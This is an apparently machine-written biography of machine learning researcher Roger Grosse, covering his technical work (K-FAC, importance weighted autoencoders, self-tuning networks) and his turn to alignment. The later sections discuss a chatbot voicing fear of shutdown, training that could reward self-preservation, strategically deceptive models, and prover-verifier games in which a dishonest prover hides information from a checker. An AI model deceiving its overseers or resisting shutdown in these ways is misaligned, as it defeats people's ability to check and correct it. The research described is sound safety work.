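# Roger Grosse: a professional biography

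## Who is Roger Grosse, and how did he become a machine learning researcher?

Roger Grosse is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. According to his homepage, he also holds the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society, is a founding member of the Vector Institute (an AI research institute in Toronto), and works as a Member of Technical Staff on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

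### Some basic ideas

In machine learning, a model is a formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, the model $y = ax$ has one parameter, $a$. If the training data is a single observation, $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, then at $a = 1$ the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. The training loss measures how badly a model fits its training data; with squared error, the loss here is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. At $a = 1$ it is −16, so increasing $a$ reduces the loss. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps in the direction opposite the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves $a$ from 1 to 2.6 and reduces the loss from 16 to 0.64.

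A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Large networks have billions of parameters, but the training procedure is much the same as the one described above.

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals and values that people intend. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this, because the loss measures only what someone managed to express as a number. Grosse came to alignment late. His early work was about fitting and choosing between models, mostly probabilistic models, which assign a probability to every possible dataset. Many of these include latent variables, which are quantities that aren't observed directly, such as which of several groups a data point belongs to.

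### Stanford and MIT

Grosse studied symbolic systems as an undergraduate at Stanford, in a programme that combines computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology, and stayed for a master's in computer science. His first two machine learning papers came from his work with Andrew Ng, then a professor there. The earliest paper on his University of Toronto *Publications* page, from 2007, is about sparse coding for audio. Sparse coding describes a signal as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which is learned from the data. The paper's "shift-invariant" version allows the same pattern to occur at any moment in a recording.

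The second paper, with Honglak Lee as first author, introduced convolutional deep belief networks and won Best Application Paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2009. A deep belief network is a stack of layers of latent variables, which researchers train one layer at a time on unlabelled data. Earlier versions needed separate parameters for every position in an image, which made them impractical for full-sized photographs. The convolutional version uses the same small pattern detectors at every position. Its first layer learned to detect edges from unlabelled photographs, and higher layers learned to detect parts of objects.

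By then Grosse was also publishing with researchers at MIT, where he received his doctorate in 2014. MIT's record of his thesis, *Model selection in compositional spaces*, lists only William Freeman, a computer vision researcher, as his advisor. According to the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* page, he studied under both Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist. The two accounts are easy to reconcile because Tenenbaum co-authored the paper on which the thesis is based.

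### A grammar of models

*Exploiting compositionality to explore a large space of model structures* won Best Student Paper at the 2012 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Grosse, Salakhutdinov and colleagues wanted a computer to choose a model's structure from the data, a choice that statisticians usually make by intuition. Given a table of Senate votes, for example, a statistician might assume that Senators form blocs, that they lie along a left–right axis, or that each has a set of yes-or-no attributes.

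They wrote each model as a short algebraic expression in which every letter stands for a random matrix. $G$ is a matrix of independent Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers, with no assumed structure. $M$ has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so it lists cluster assignments. $B$ holds independent zeros and ones, to represent binary attributes, and $C$ adds up rows cumulatively, to model change over time. Every model starts as $G$, and a few rules then allow replacements. For example, $G \to MG + G$ clusters the rows, $G \to GM^T + G$ clusters the columns, and $G \to GG + G$ finds a low-rank approximation (a description of the table by a few underlying dimensions). Linguists call such a system a context-free grammar.

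A toy case shows the rules at work. Suppose four Senators cast four votes, with 1 for yea and −1 for nay:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under $G$ these are sixteen unrelated numbers. Now apply the row-clustering rule to get $MG + G$. The first two Senators go in one cluster and the last two in another, and the new $G$ holds the two cluster centres:

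$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trailing $+\,G$, which holds variation within clusters, is zero here. But the matrix of centres is itself a $G$, so the rules apply to it too, and its columns plainly come in pairs. Column clustering splits it again:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

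The full model is now $M(GM^T + G) + G$, which statisticians had already devised by hand and named co-clustering. It replaces the original sixteen numbers with four numbers and two lists of assignments.

Three rounds of replacement reach 2,496 different models, too many to fit one by one, so the search is greedy. It applies every rule to the current model, scores the results, keeps the best three and expands only those. A model's score is the probability it gives to rows and columns that the researchers held back from fitting. The search stops when another round improves the score by less than one nat (a unit of log-probability) per row and column, a cutoff Grosse and colleagues call arbitrary. Fitting remains computationally manageable because each rule has its own small algorithm, and later rounds work on the component matrices, which are much smaller than the data.

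On artificial 200 × 200 matrices, where the right answer was known, the search recovered seven of ten structures whenever the noise was no stronger than the signal. Under heavy noise it mostly fell back to simpler models. It never settled on the most elaborate of the ten. The same code, run on four real datasets, gave these results:

| Dataset | Structure selected | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
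| Motion capture of a person walking | $C(GG + G) + G$ | Joint angles change smoothly over time and move together |
| Patches of natural images | $(\exp(GG + G) \circ G)G + G$ | Each patch mixes a few patterns, and the strengths of the patterns are related |
| Answers about 1,000 nouns from the game 20 Questions | $M(GG + G) + G$ | Nouns form clusters, and the clusters differ along a few dimensions |
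| US Senate votes, 2009–2010 | $(MG + G)M^T + G$ | Votes form clusters, and so do Senators |

The nouns fell into 39 recognisable clusters, such as clothing, tools and body parts. The dimension that separated them most was living versus nonliving, followed by large versus small. For the Senate, the search clustered the votes before the Senators, the reverse of the toy case. In slides that share the paper's title, Grosse reports 22 clusters of votes and 11 of Senators, with no cluster crossing party lines.

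Real data have no answer key, so "plausible" is the most one can say for these, and on several datasets rival structures scored about as well. The image result is the most striking. In three rounds the search went from a low-rank model to sparse coding to a model of how pattern strengths depend on one another, which is the order in which vision researchers had published those ideas over about two decades. (The people who chose the rules knew that history, which tempers the feat somewhat.)

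Grosse also applied the idea to time series, building a similar search over models of curves with David Duvenaud, James Lloyd, Tenenbaum and Zoubin Ghahramani. A follow-up system generated reports of its findings in English.

Around the same time, he co-created Metacademy, an open-source website for people teaching themselves machine learning. *On Metacademy and knowledge graphs*, a post on the blog foldl.me, describes how the site links a long list of concepts in one dependency graph and gives prerequisites and learning resources for each. Readers can use the graph to find what they need to study before a given topic.

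### The Toronto postdoc

Grosse then moved to the University of Toronto as a postdoctoral fellow. The notice for a talk he gave at Princeton in April 2016 (Grosse, 2016) places him in Toronto's machine learning group at the time. It mentions an NDSEG fellowship, which the US Department of Defense gives to graduate students, and a Banting fellowship, which Canada's research councils fund. The *Roger Grosse* page from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his AI chair, dates the Banting to 2015. *U of T students awarded Vanier and Banting scholarships* (2014), in the student newspaper The Varsity, put the award's value at $70,000, for up to two years.

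The notice mentions no postdoctoral supervisor. Grosse's most regular senior collaborator was Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former student of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Salakhutdinov was a postdoc at MIT from 2009 to 2011 and then joined the University of Toronto faculty, according to the university's *Brief Biosketch* of him. He and Grosse wrote seven papers together between 2012 and 2017, starting with the grammar paper. Grosse also began K-FAC, a method for training neural networks faster, with James Martens in Toronto.

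Much of the rest of his postdoctoral work went back to a problem that the grammar paper had sidestepped. The standard Bayesian score for comparing models is the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the observed data after averaging over everything unobserved:

$$p(y) = \int p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $y$ is the data and $\theta$ is the parameters and latent variables. For example, one model of a coin might assume that it is fair, while a more flexible model treats every degree of bias as equally likely. If four tosses all come up heads, the fair-coin model gives that sequence a probability of 1/16 and the flexible model gives it 1/5. For two heads followed by two tails, the probabilities are 1/16 and 1/30. The flexible model scores higher only when a biased coin fits the data much better than a fair one, so the score penalizes complexity.

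The integral takes one line for a coin, but with 100 yes-or-no attributes there are $2^{100}$ combinations to add up for each data point. Random sampling doesn't help, because a random guess at the parameters almost never explains the data, and the rare guesses that do make up nearly the whole total. The result is also hard to check, because an estimator returns only one number, and one can't detect a bug or a missed region of good explanations from that number. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) reports that very different methods can agree closely and all be far off.

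They bracketed the true value between two estimates. The lower one comes from an existing method, annealed importance sampling, which draws $\theta$ from the prior (the distribution assumed before any data are observed) and moves it through a series of distributions that gradually give the data more influence, multiplying a weight by a new factor at each step. The weight equals the true value on average, but its logarithm tends to be lower than the true log value. The chance that the logarithm is too high by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$, or under 0.7 percent for 5 nats.

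A lower bound requires only some good explanations of the data, but an upper bound is harder to get because it has to rule out any others. Grosse and colleagues got one by running the same procedure backwards, from the posterior (the distribution of $\theta$ given the data) to the prior. This gives an estimate of $1/p(y)$ that is right on average, and its reciprocal tends to overestimate $p(y)$.

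The backward run has to start from an exact sample of the posterior, which is normally unavailable. But if the researcher simulates the data by drawing $\theta$ from the prior and then $y$ from the model, that $\theta$ is an exact posterior sample. More computation brings the two bounds closer together, and once they agree to within about a nat, the answer is effectively known.

The method works only on simulated data, because the three had no accurate upper bound for real datasets. They used it to test other estimators against a known answer on three kinds of model (clustering, low-rank and binary attributes), which are also three of the grammar's rules. An early version of the method is in Grosse's thesis.

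### Importance weighted autoencoders

A better-known paper from that year uses the same inequality, that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. It concerns variational autoencoders, which pair two neural networks. A generative network turns latent variables into data, such as images, and a recognition network takes an image and samples latent variables that could have produced it. Training the pair on the exact log-likelihood is intractable, so researchers maximise a lower bound instead. The weight of each sample is the joint probability of the image and the sample, divided by the probability with which the recognition network proposes that sample, and the bound is the average log weight.

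This penalizes bad guesses severely. If two guesses have weights 1 and 0.01, the average of their logs is −2.3, although the first guess was fine. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) drew $k$ guesses and averaged their weights before taking the log, which gives −0.68 in this example. They proved that the bound never gets looser as $k$ grows, and that it approaches the true log-likelihood if the weights are bounded. With this bound, the recognition network can miss fairly often, so the generative network can learn latent structure that is harder to guess.

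On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their larger network with 50 guesses reached a test loss of 82.90 nats, against 84.78 for an ordinary variational autoencoder that also drew 50. It used 33 of its 150 latent dimensions, while the ordinary one used 22. To find out why so many went unused, Burda and colleagues took a smaller network trained the ordinary way and continued training it with the new objective, which raised the number of active dimensions from 19 to 22. Switching from the new objective to the ordinary one lowered the number from 25 to 23. So the ordinary objective itself was making dimensions inactive, and poor optimisation was at most part of the cause. On Omniglot, a set of characters from many alphabets, the new method beat the ordinary autoencoder but remained slightly behind an older type of model.

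Two years later, Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017) showed in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* that the method can also be read as the ordinary bound applied to a more complex distribution of guesses. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) still includes the method among the main variants of the variational autoencoder, and *Memorize Early, Then Query* (2026) uses the method's bound, with just two guesses, to detect outliers in data.

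## What did he work on as a professor at Toronto, and with whom?

Grosse became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in 2016, according to his profile at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. He also spent a spring term at the institute as a Member of the School of Mathematics. Companies were then hiring neural network researchers as fast as universities could train them. The University of Toronto's *Vector Institute points to Toronto as the global hot spot* reports that virtually all the new PhDs were leaving Canada.

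The Vector Institute, an independent non-profit that opened in March 2017, was partly a response to this. One of its aims was to produce more deep learning graduates than any other institution in the world, according to its *News release* (2017). The University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched* reports that Ontario put in 50 million Canadian dollars, the federal government promised another 40 to 50 million, and more than 30 companies pledged over 80 million across ten years. Toronto academics led the planning, and the article pictures Grosse with the group, next to Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Zemel, David Duvenaud and others.

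As a founding member, Grosse belonged to the small faculty that the Vector Institute started with, which ten new members joined that October. He stayed at the university. The institute doesn't admit students or grant degrees, so anyone who wants to do a doctorate with him still applies to the computer science department.

In 2017 he received a Connaught New Researcher Award and a Canada Research Chair in Probabilistic Inference and Deep Learning, a federally funded professorship. He also received an Early Researcher Award from Ontario and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which CIFAR renewed in 2023. CIFAR dates its chair to 2017 and the Ontario award to 2018, but the Institute for Advanced Study dates the chair to 2018 and the award to 2017. In 2021 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which is for early-career scientists. The university has since promoted him to associate professor, but neither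 his homepage nor his CIFAR profile gives the date.

### K-FAC

Much of his later work on training neural networks builds on K-FAC, which he developed with James Martens while still a postdoc. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) addresses a basic weakness of gradient descent, which uses the same step size in every direction.

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$ and both parameters start at 1. The gradient is $100a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other. Any step size above 0.02 makes $a$ overshoot the minimum at 0 by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, $a$ reaches 0 in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only 1 percent per step and is still at 0.37 after a hundred. The numbers 100 and 1 are the curvatures, the rates at which the gradient itself changes. Dividing each gradient by its curvature gives a step that takes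 both parameters to 0 at once.

In a real network the steep and shallow directions don't line up with individual parameters, so a list of curvatures isn't enough. One needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. Martens and Grosse used a close relative, the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

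The average is over training inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. $F$ measures how much the predictions change when the parameters change, and multiplying the gradient of the loss by $F^{-1}$ gives the natural gradient. With the usual loss functions, $F$ equals a standard approximation to the Hessian, so Newton's method with that approximation gives the same step.

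For large networks, $F$ is too big to store or invert directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block of $F$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{12}$. At four bytes per entry, the block would take up four terabytes, and the graphics card in the 2015 experiments had three gigabytes. Inverting the block by the textbook method would take about $10^{18}$ operations. Other researchers had kept only the diagonal, which takes much less computation but gave little improvement. Martens's earlier method, Hessian-free optimization, never stores the matrix, but it can require hundreds of extra passes through the network for each update.

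K-FAC relies on a fact about how gradients arise in a layer. Let $a$ be the vector of the layer's inputs for one training example, and let $g$ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weighted sums that the layer computes. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is just $g_i a_j$, so the million gradients for one example come from only 2,000 numbers. An entry of $F$ is then the average of a product of four of them, $a_j a_l g_i g_k$. Martens and Grosse replaced the average of this product with the product of two averages:

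$$F_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which puts a scaled copy of the second matrix in place of each entry of the first. With two inputs, for example:

$$A \otimes S = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11}S & A_{12}S \\ A_{21}S & A_{22}S \end{pmatrix}$$

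Its inverse has the same form, $(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, which makes the method practical. For the layer above, $A$ and $S$ are each 1,000 by 1,000, so inverting both takes about $2 \times 10^9$ operations, and the large matrix never has to be written out. If $\nabla_W$ is the gradient arranged in the shape of the layer's weight matrix, the step is in the direction $-S^{-1}\,\nabla_W\,A^{-1}$.

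The replacement is inexact because the products of inputs are not independent of the products of derivatives. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation and expect it never to be exact under realistic conditions, but it captured the coarse structure of $F$ on a small digit-recognition network. They also ignored most interactions between layers and added "damping", which shortens the step where the quadratic approximation of the loss is unreliable. Tom Heskes had proposed a similar factorization in 2000, with a fixed amount of damping set by hand. Martens and Grosse found that adjusting the damping during training and rescaling each step using the exact $F$ were both crucial to making the idea work.

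A useful side effect is that the units of the data don't affect the predictions of a basic version of K-FAC, without damping. It goes through the same sequence of predictions whether an image's pixels range from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, while ordinary gradient descent takes a different path when the pixels are rescaled.

They tested K-FAC on three autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, using images of digits, curves and faces. They compared it with gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, in a version that Martens and three other researchers had already tuned for these problems. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per update. Each update took more computation, mostly because the batches grew from 1,000 images to the whole training set by the 500th update, but K-FAC was still far ahead in elapsed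 time. The paper reports this as curves and gives no single speed-up factor. Without momentum, K-FAC wasn't significantly faster than the tuned method. The curves show error on the training images, so they measure training speed, not how well the networks handled new images.

Grosse's University of Toronto publications page lists versions of K-FAC for convolutional layers (2016), training across many machines (2017) and reinforcement learning (2017). EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, was later used for a different purpose, computing influence functions for large language models.

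### Batch size

Grosse describes his research style as "theory-driven empiricism" in his Future of Life Institute profile. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between his group and researchers at Google, is a good example.

Training software estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, and many chips can share the work. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed. Beyond a "critical batch size" the gains fall off quickly. Finding that point by experiment means training a network hundreds of times, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a model simple enough to solve with algebra. They took a bowl-shaped loss and added random noise to its gradient. In a direction with curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, with step size $\alpha$ and batch size $B$, the expected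 loss after $t$ steps is:

$$(1-\alpha h)^{2t}\,\ell_0 \;+\; \left(1-(1-\alpha h)^{2t}\right)\frac{\alpha c}{2B(2-\alpha h)}$$

The first term is what remains of the starting loss, $\ell_0$. The second is a floor caused by the noise. With $h$, $c$ and $B$ set to 1, a step size of 0.1 removes 19 percent of the remaining starting loss per step and ends at a floor of 0.026. A step size of 0.5 removes 75 percent, but its floor is 0.167. Raising the batch size to 10 lowers that floor to 0.017, so faster methods are useful when batches are large.

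The same trade-off applies to other ways of speeding up training. In the model, momentum at small batch sizes is equivalent to a larger step size, so it doesn't help. Preconditioning, or rescaling the gradient by a matrix as K-FAC does, helps most at large batch sizes and slightly at small ones. To get numbers from the model, Zhang and colleagues simulated it with 10,000 directions, with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on and noise proportional to curvature, and each simulation took seconds.

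They then trained five kinds of network on three image tasks and one language task, retuning every optimizer at every batch size. The results matched the predictions well. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, ahead of Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Momentum needed as many steps as plain gradient descent at small batch sizes and fewer at large ones. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the optimizers by number of steps, and a K-FAC step takes more computation than the others. On one of the larger image networks, the gaps between optimizers were also much smaller when they measured accuracy on the training set instead of on held-out images.

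*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compares optimizers for pretraining language models. It leaves out K-FAC but includes its relatives Shampoo and SOAP, which also keep two small matrices per layer, one for each side of the weight matrix. It also includes Muon, which reshapes the whole update matrix at once and is usually used for a network's weight matrices, with Adam used for the remaining parameters. Dang and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately at each batch size, on a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens (pieces of words). SOAP did best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo.

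They returned to the noisy quadratic model to explain the reversal. They proved that plain gradient descent can beat Newton's method, which uses the full inverse curvature, at small batch sizes and lose to it at large ones, even when both have their best settings. This result is less favourable to preconditioning than the 2019 simulations were. They also checked their explanation on a real language model by increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training, which left the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed between 35 and 59.5 percent of the gap over the next stretch of training. Doing the same with 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 percent.

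### Networks that tune themselves

In his doctorate, Grosse used a grammar of models to try to automate a choice that experts make by hand. At Toronto he also tried to automate the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't learn, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. Researchers usually train the network many times with different values and keep the settings that do best on held-out validation data.

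A model with one weight, $w$, is small enough to solve by hand. Its training loss is $(w-3)^2 + \lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and its validation loss is $(w-2)^2$. Training to completion gives $w = 3/(1+\lambda)$, so the best penalty is $\lambda = 0.5$, which brings $w$ to 2. But $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the validation loss and affects it only through the trained weight, so one can't find the best penalty by simply following that loss's gradient. The formula $3/(1+\lambda)$ is called the "best response", and nobody can write it down for a real network.

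MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Tuning Networks*, trained the network to approximate its own best response. Each layer has its ordinary weights plus a second set, and the hyperparameters determine how much of the second set to add to each row:

$$W(\lambda) = W_{\text{elem}} + (V\lambda) \odot_{\text{row}} W_{\text{hyper}}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and five hyperparameters, this takes about two million numbers instead of one million, which is manageable. Training alternates between two steps. The first makes small random changes to the hyperparameters and adjusts the weights to suit the new values, so the network learns how its weights should respond. The second holds that response fixed and moves the hyperparameters in the direction that lowers the validation loss.

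The approximation only has to be good near the current settings. MacKay and colleagues proved that a linear response fitted this way has exactly the right slope when the training loss is quadratic, but this isn't guaranteed for real networks. If the range of the random nudges is too narrow, the network never learns the slope, and if it is too wide, a linear response can't fit, so the method adjusts the range as it goes.

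Unlike earlier gradient-based methods, this one doesn't need to differentiate the training loss with respect to a hyperparameter, so it can tune whole-number hyperparameters, such as how many holes to cut out of each training image. It beat the competing methods on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Part of its advantage came from changing hyperparameters during training, and the schedules it produced did better than fixed values.

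### Theorem proving and the work with Yuhuai Wu

Grosse also worked, mostly with Yuhuai Wu, on teaching neural networks to reason mathematically. His publications page lists INT (2021), a benchmark of inequalities that tests whether a theorem prover generalizes, and LIME (2021), on learning the primitives of mathematical reasoning. REFACTOR (2024) extracts theorems from existing proofs, much as a mathematician might turn part of a long argument into a lemma.

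The two also worked with Cem Anil and others on how networks handle problems harder than the ones they trained on. Their 2022 paper is about equilibrium models, which repeat the same computation until the result settles, so a user can give a hard problem more time. According to Anil's University of Toronto page, the models that did best on harder problems tended to be those that settled in the same state wherever they started. Encouraging this property improved performance on hard problems and penalizing it made performance worse, so the link is probably not a coincidence.

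### Students and collaborators

Of Grosse's students, Anil most clearly followed Grosse's path. In 2019, the year he finished his engineering degree at Toronto, he and James Lucas shared first authorship of a paper with Grosse on networks whose output can't change much when the input changes slightly. This property makes it possible to prove that small alterations to an image won't change the network's answer. Earlier designs lost too much of the gradient between layers. Anil and his colleagues fixed this by having each layer sort small groups of numbers, and obtained the guarantees with little loss of accuracy. Anil then did his doctorate under Grosse and Hinton, and is now a research scientist on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where Grosse also works.

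On his University of Toronto group page, Grosse writes that he likes supervising undergraduates and that several have published first-author papers at leading conferences. Sicong (Sheldon) Huang worked for Grosse as a summer research assistant in 2017 and then as a part-time student researcher until April 2018, according to Huang's University of Toronto CV. Huang was first author of TimbreTron (2019), whose method makes a recording of one instrument sound like another while keeping the pitch and rhythm.

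Grosse's collaborators include two faculty colleagues, Jimmy Ba and Duvenaud. Duvenaud had worked with him since the search over models of curves, and co-authored the work on self-tuning networks. Ba worked on the distributed version of K-FAC and on much of the mathematical reasoning research. Martens, who developed K-FAC with Grosse, had moved to DeepMind by 2019.

The most frequent co-authors on the publications page are Guodong Zhang, with eleven papers including preprints, and Juhan Bae and Yuhuai Wu, with ten each. Lucas, Shengyang Sun and Paul Vicol have six or seven each. Co-authorship doesn't establish supervision. For example, Michael Zhang wrote two papers with Grosse and Bae, but his page, *Michael Zhang*, lists Ba as his supervisor.

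Guodong Zhang, first author of the batch-size paper, received his Toronto doctorate in June 2023. He told Goldberg (*The future of AI is in good hands*, 2023) that AI safety is "one of the most important and impactful problems we face today". His University of Toronto page lists his focus as training, tuning and aligning large language models. Wu and Anil contributed to Minerva (2022), a language model with extra training on technical material. It correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate-level science and economics problems.

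## Why did he turn to AI alignment, and how did he come to join Anthropic?

Grosse explained why he turned to AI alignment while he was still an assistant professor, in a public statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The statement is undated, but the institute's photo file of him dates from September 2021. He wrote that people had built dangerous technologies before, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals in conflict with human goals. Machines smarter than people seemed likely to him within a few decades, and he wrote that "our only hope for a good outcome" was to prepare well in advance.

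Grosse intended to focus on safety as much as he could while keeping up the quality of his research. He listed directions that built on what his group already knew, including networks whose answers are easy to check, better tools for understanding networks, and scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size, data and computation. He also wanted to know when training produces "mesa-optimizers", models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one their developers intended.

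In 2024 he told University of Toronto Magazine that he had long followed discussions of AI risk and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI would probably end badly, but had thought such AI was far away. In 2019, he said, he would have told anyone who asked that deep learning could do amazing things but couldn't reason. So he changed his mind mainly about timing. If the photograph reliably dates his statement, he had started to do so about a year before ChatGPT came out.

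The magazine also asked him about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sent a journalist messages about wanting to be human and fearing a shutdown. Grosse didn't think the chatbot was conscious or afraid. It might have been producing a variation on science fiction in its training data. He would find it "much more concerning" if some part of the training had rewarded self-preservation, creating a survival instinct. The messages would look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires tracing the output back to its causes in training. His work on influence functions, which he extended to large language models at Anthropic in 2023, is an attempt to do that.

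In April 2024, he said on the University of Toronto podcast *What Now?* that as models become more capable, developers also have to keep them secure from bad actors and be able to make sure that they won't intentionally carry out harmful plans. That September he took part in a panel on AI safety in Toronto. According to *Techophilosophy* (2024), a report for a student newsletter, he explained Anthropic's AI safety levels, which are modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 systems pose no serious risk. He placed the systems of the time at level 2, which calls for regular monitoring and testing. Level 3 covers systems that people could easily misuse, for example to speed up weapons manufacture. Anthropic hadn't yet defined level 4, but it might cover systems that can carry out a whole plan on their own.

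At the same event he disputed the common view that fears about AI come from science fiction. In the University of Toronto's *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics*, he traces the early reasoning to philosophy. Nobody could run experiments on systems that didn't exist, so people used thought experiments, such as an AI with one specific role whose every action serves that role. For a researcher with Grosse's empirical style, this left little to work on until more capable systems arrived. He also said that developers' assurances of "Trust us" were not a good foundation for policy, and that showing a dangerous model to be safe would take new research. (He has since worked on safety cases at Anthropic, which are one answer to this.)

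On his homepage, Grosse now writes that, because AI is advancing so quickly, alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now". He lists four questions:

- Which training examples were responsible for a surprising behaviour?
- How can developers assure the safety of systems that are capable of strategic deception?
- How can people get reliable information from models they don't fully trust?
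- How can developers efficiently remove dangerous or unwanted information from a trained model?

### Prover-verifier games

His group was already working on the problem of untrusted models in 2021. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took an idea from computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A weak but trusted verifier can often use evidence from a stronger prover to check an answer it couldn't have found itself, even if the prover is dishonest.

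For example, suppose a verifier must decide whether 8,051 is composite, meaning that it has a factor other than 1 and itself. If the verifier can do only one division, it will probably not find a factor on its own. But if the prover sends 83, one division shows that 8,051 is composite, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. For 8,053, which is prime, no message can pass the check. This protocol is "complete" because a helpful prover can always get a "yes" when "yes" is correct, and "sound" because no prover can get a "yes" when "yes" is wrong.

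Anil and colleagues wanted two neural networks to discover such protocols by playing a game. Training rewards the verifier for the correct answer and the prover for a "yes", whatever the truth. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the prover's message, $y$ the correct answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and $p$ the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The losses, which training averages over many questions, are:

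$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}} = -\log p(y \mid x, z) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prover}} = -\log p(1 \mid x, z)$$

The two networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

The outcome depends on which player moves first by committing to a strategy for all questions, because the other then picks the best reply. Suppose the prover moves first, half the correct answers are "yes", and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the prover sends a real factor whenever there is one, the verifier learns to say "yes" to real factors and "no" to everything else. The prover's loss is then close to 0 on composite numbers, but if the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 on primes, the loss there is 4.6 and the average is about 2.3. If the prover instead sends the same useless message every time, the verifier's best reply is to give "yes" a probability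 of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, a strategy Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

A verifier that moves first can commit to saying "yes" only when the number it receives is a real factor. The prover's best reply is then to send a factor whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound, provided that the verifier is capable of such a protocol and commits before it sees the question. If it saw the question first, it could commit to the right answer for that one question and never learn to check anything. When both players move at once, the good protocol is still an equilibrium, but the players can also get stuck in another where the verifier ignores every message, and neither can get out of it alone.

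The verifier-first game requires a lot of computation, so they trained the two networks in the simultaneous version and then tested the verifier's robustness. They froze the verifier and tried to fool it, either by training the prover further or by adjusting the messages directly.

In the simpler of their two tasks, the prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 tokens. It can't send the token "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1, and the other tokens prove nothing. The verifier sees only the token and should answer 1 only if the token is "1". The verifier learned this rule, and neither attack fooled it.

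The other task used 10 × 10 images of red and blue pixels. Each image contained a plus sign, and its colour determined the answer. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to choose which part. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When the plus was the wrong colour, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim. The frozen verifier accepted all the true cases. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99 percent of those that used directly adjusted messages.

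For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained other verifiers with a fully cooperative prover. Those verifiers never had a reason to check, and once the prover turned against them they accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables report this as zero "precision", but a verifier that accepts all the true cases can't have zero precision. The captions use the word "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the numbers.)

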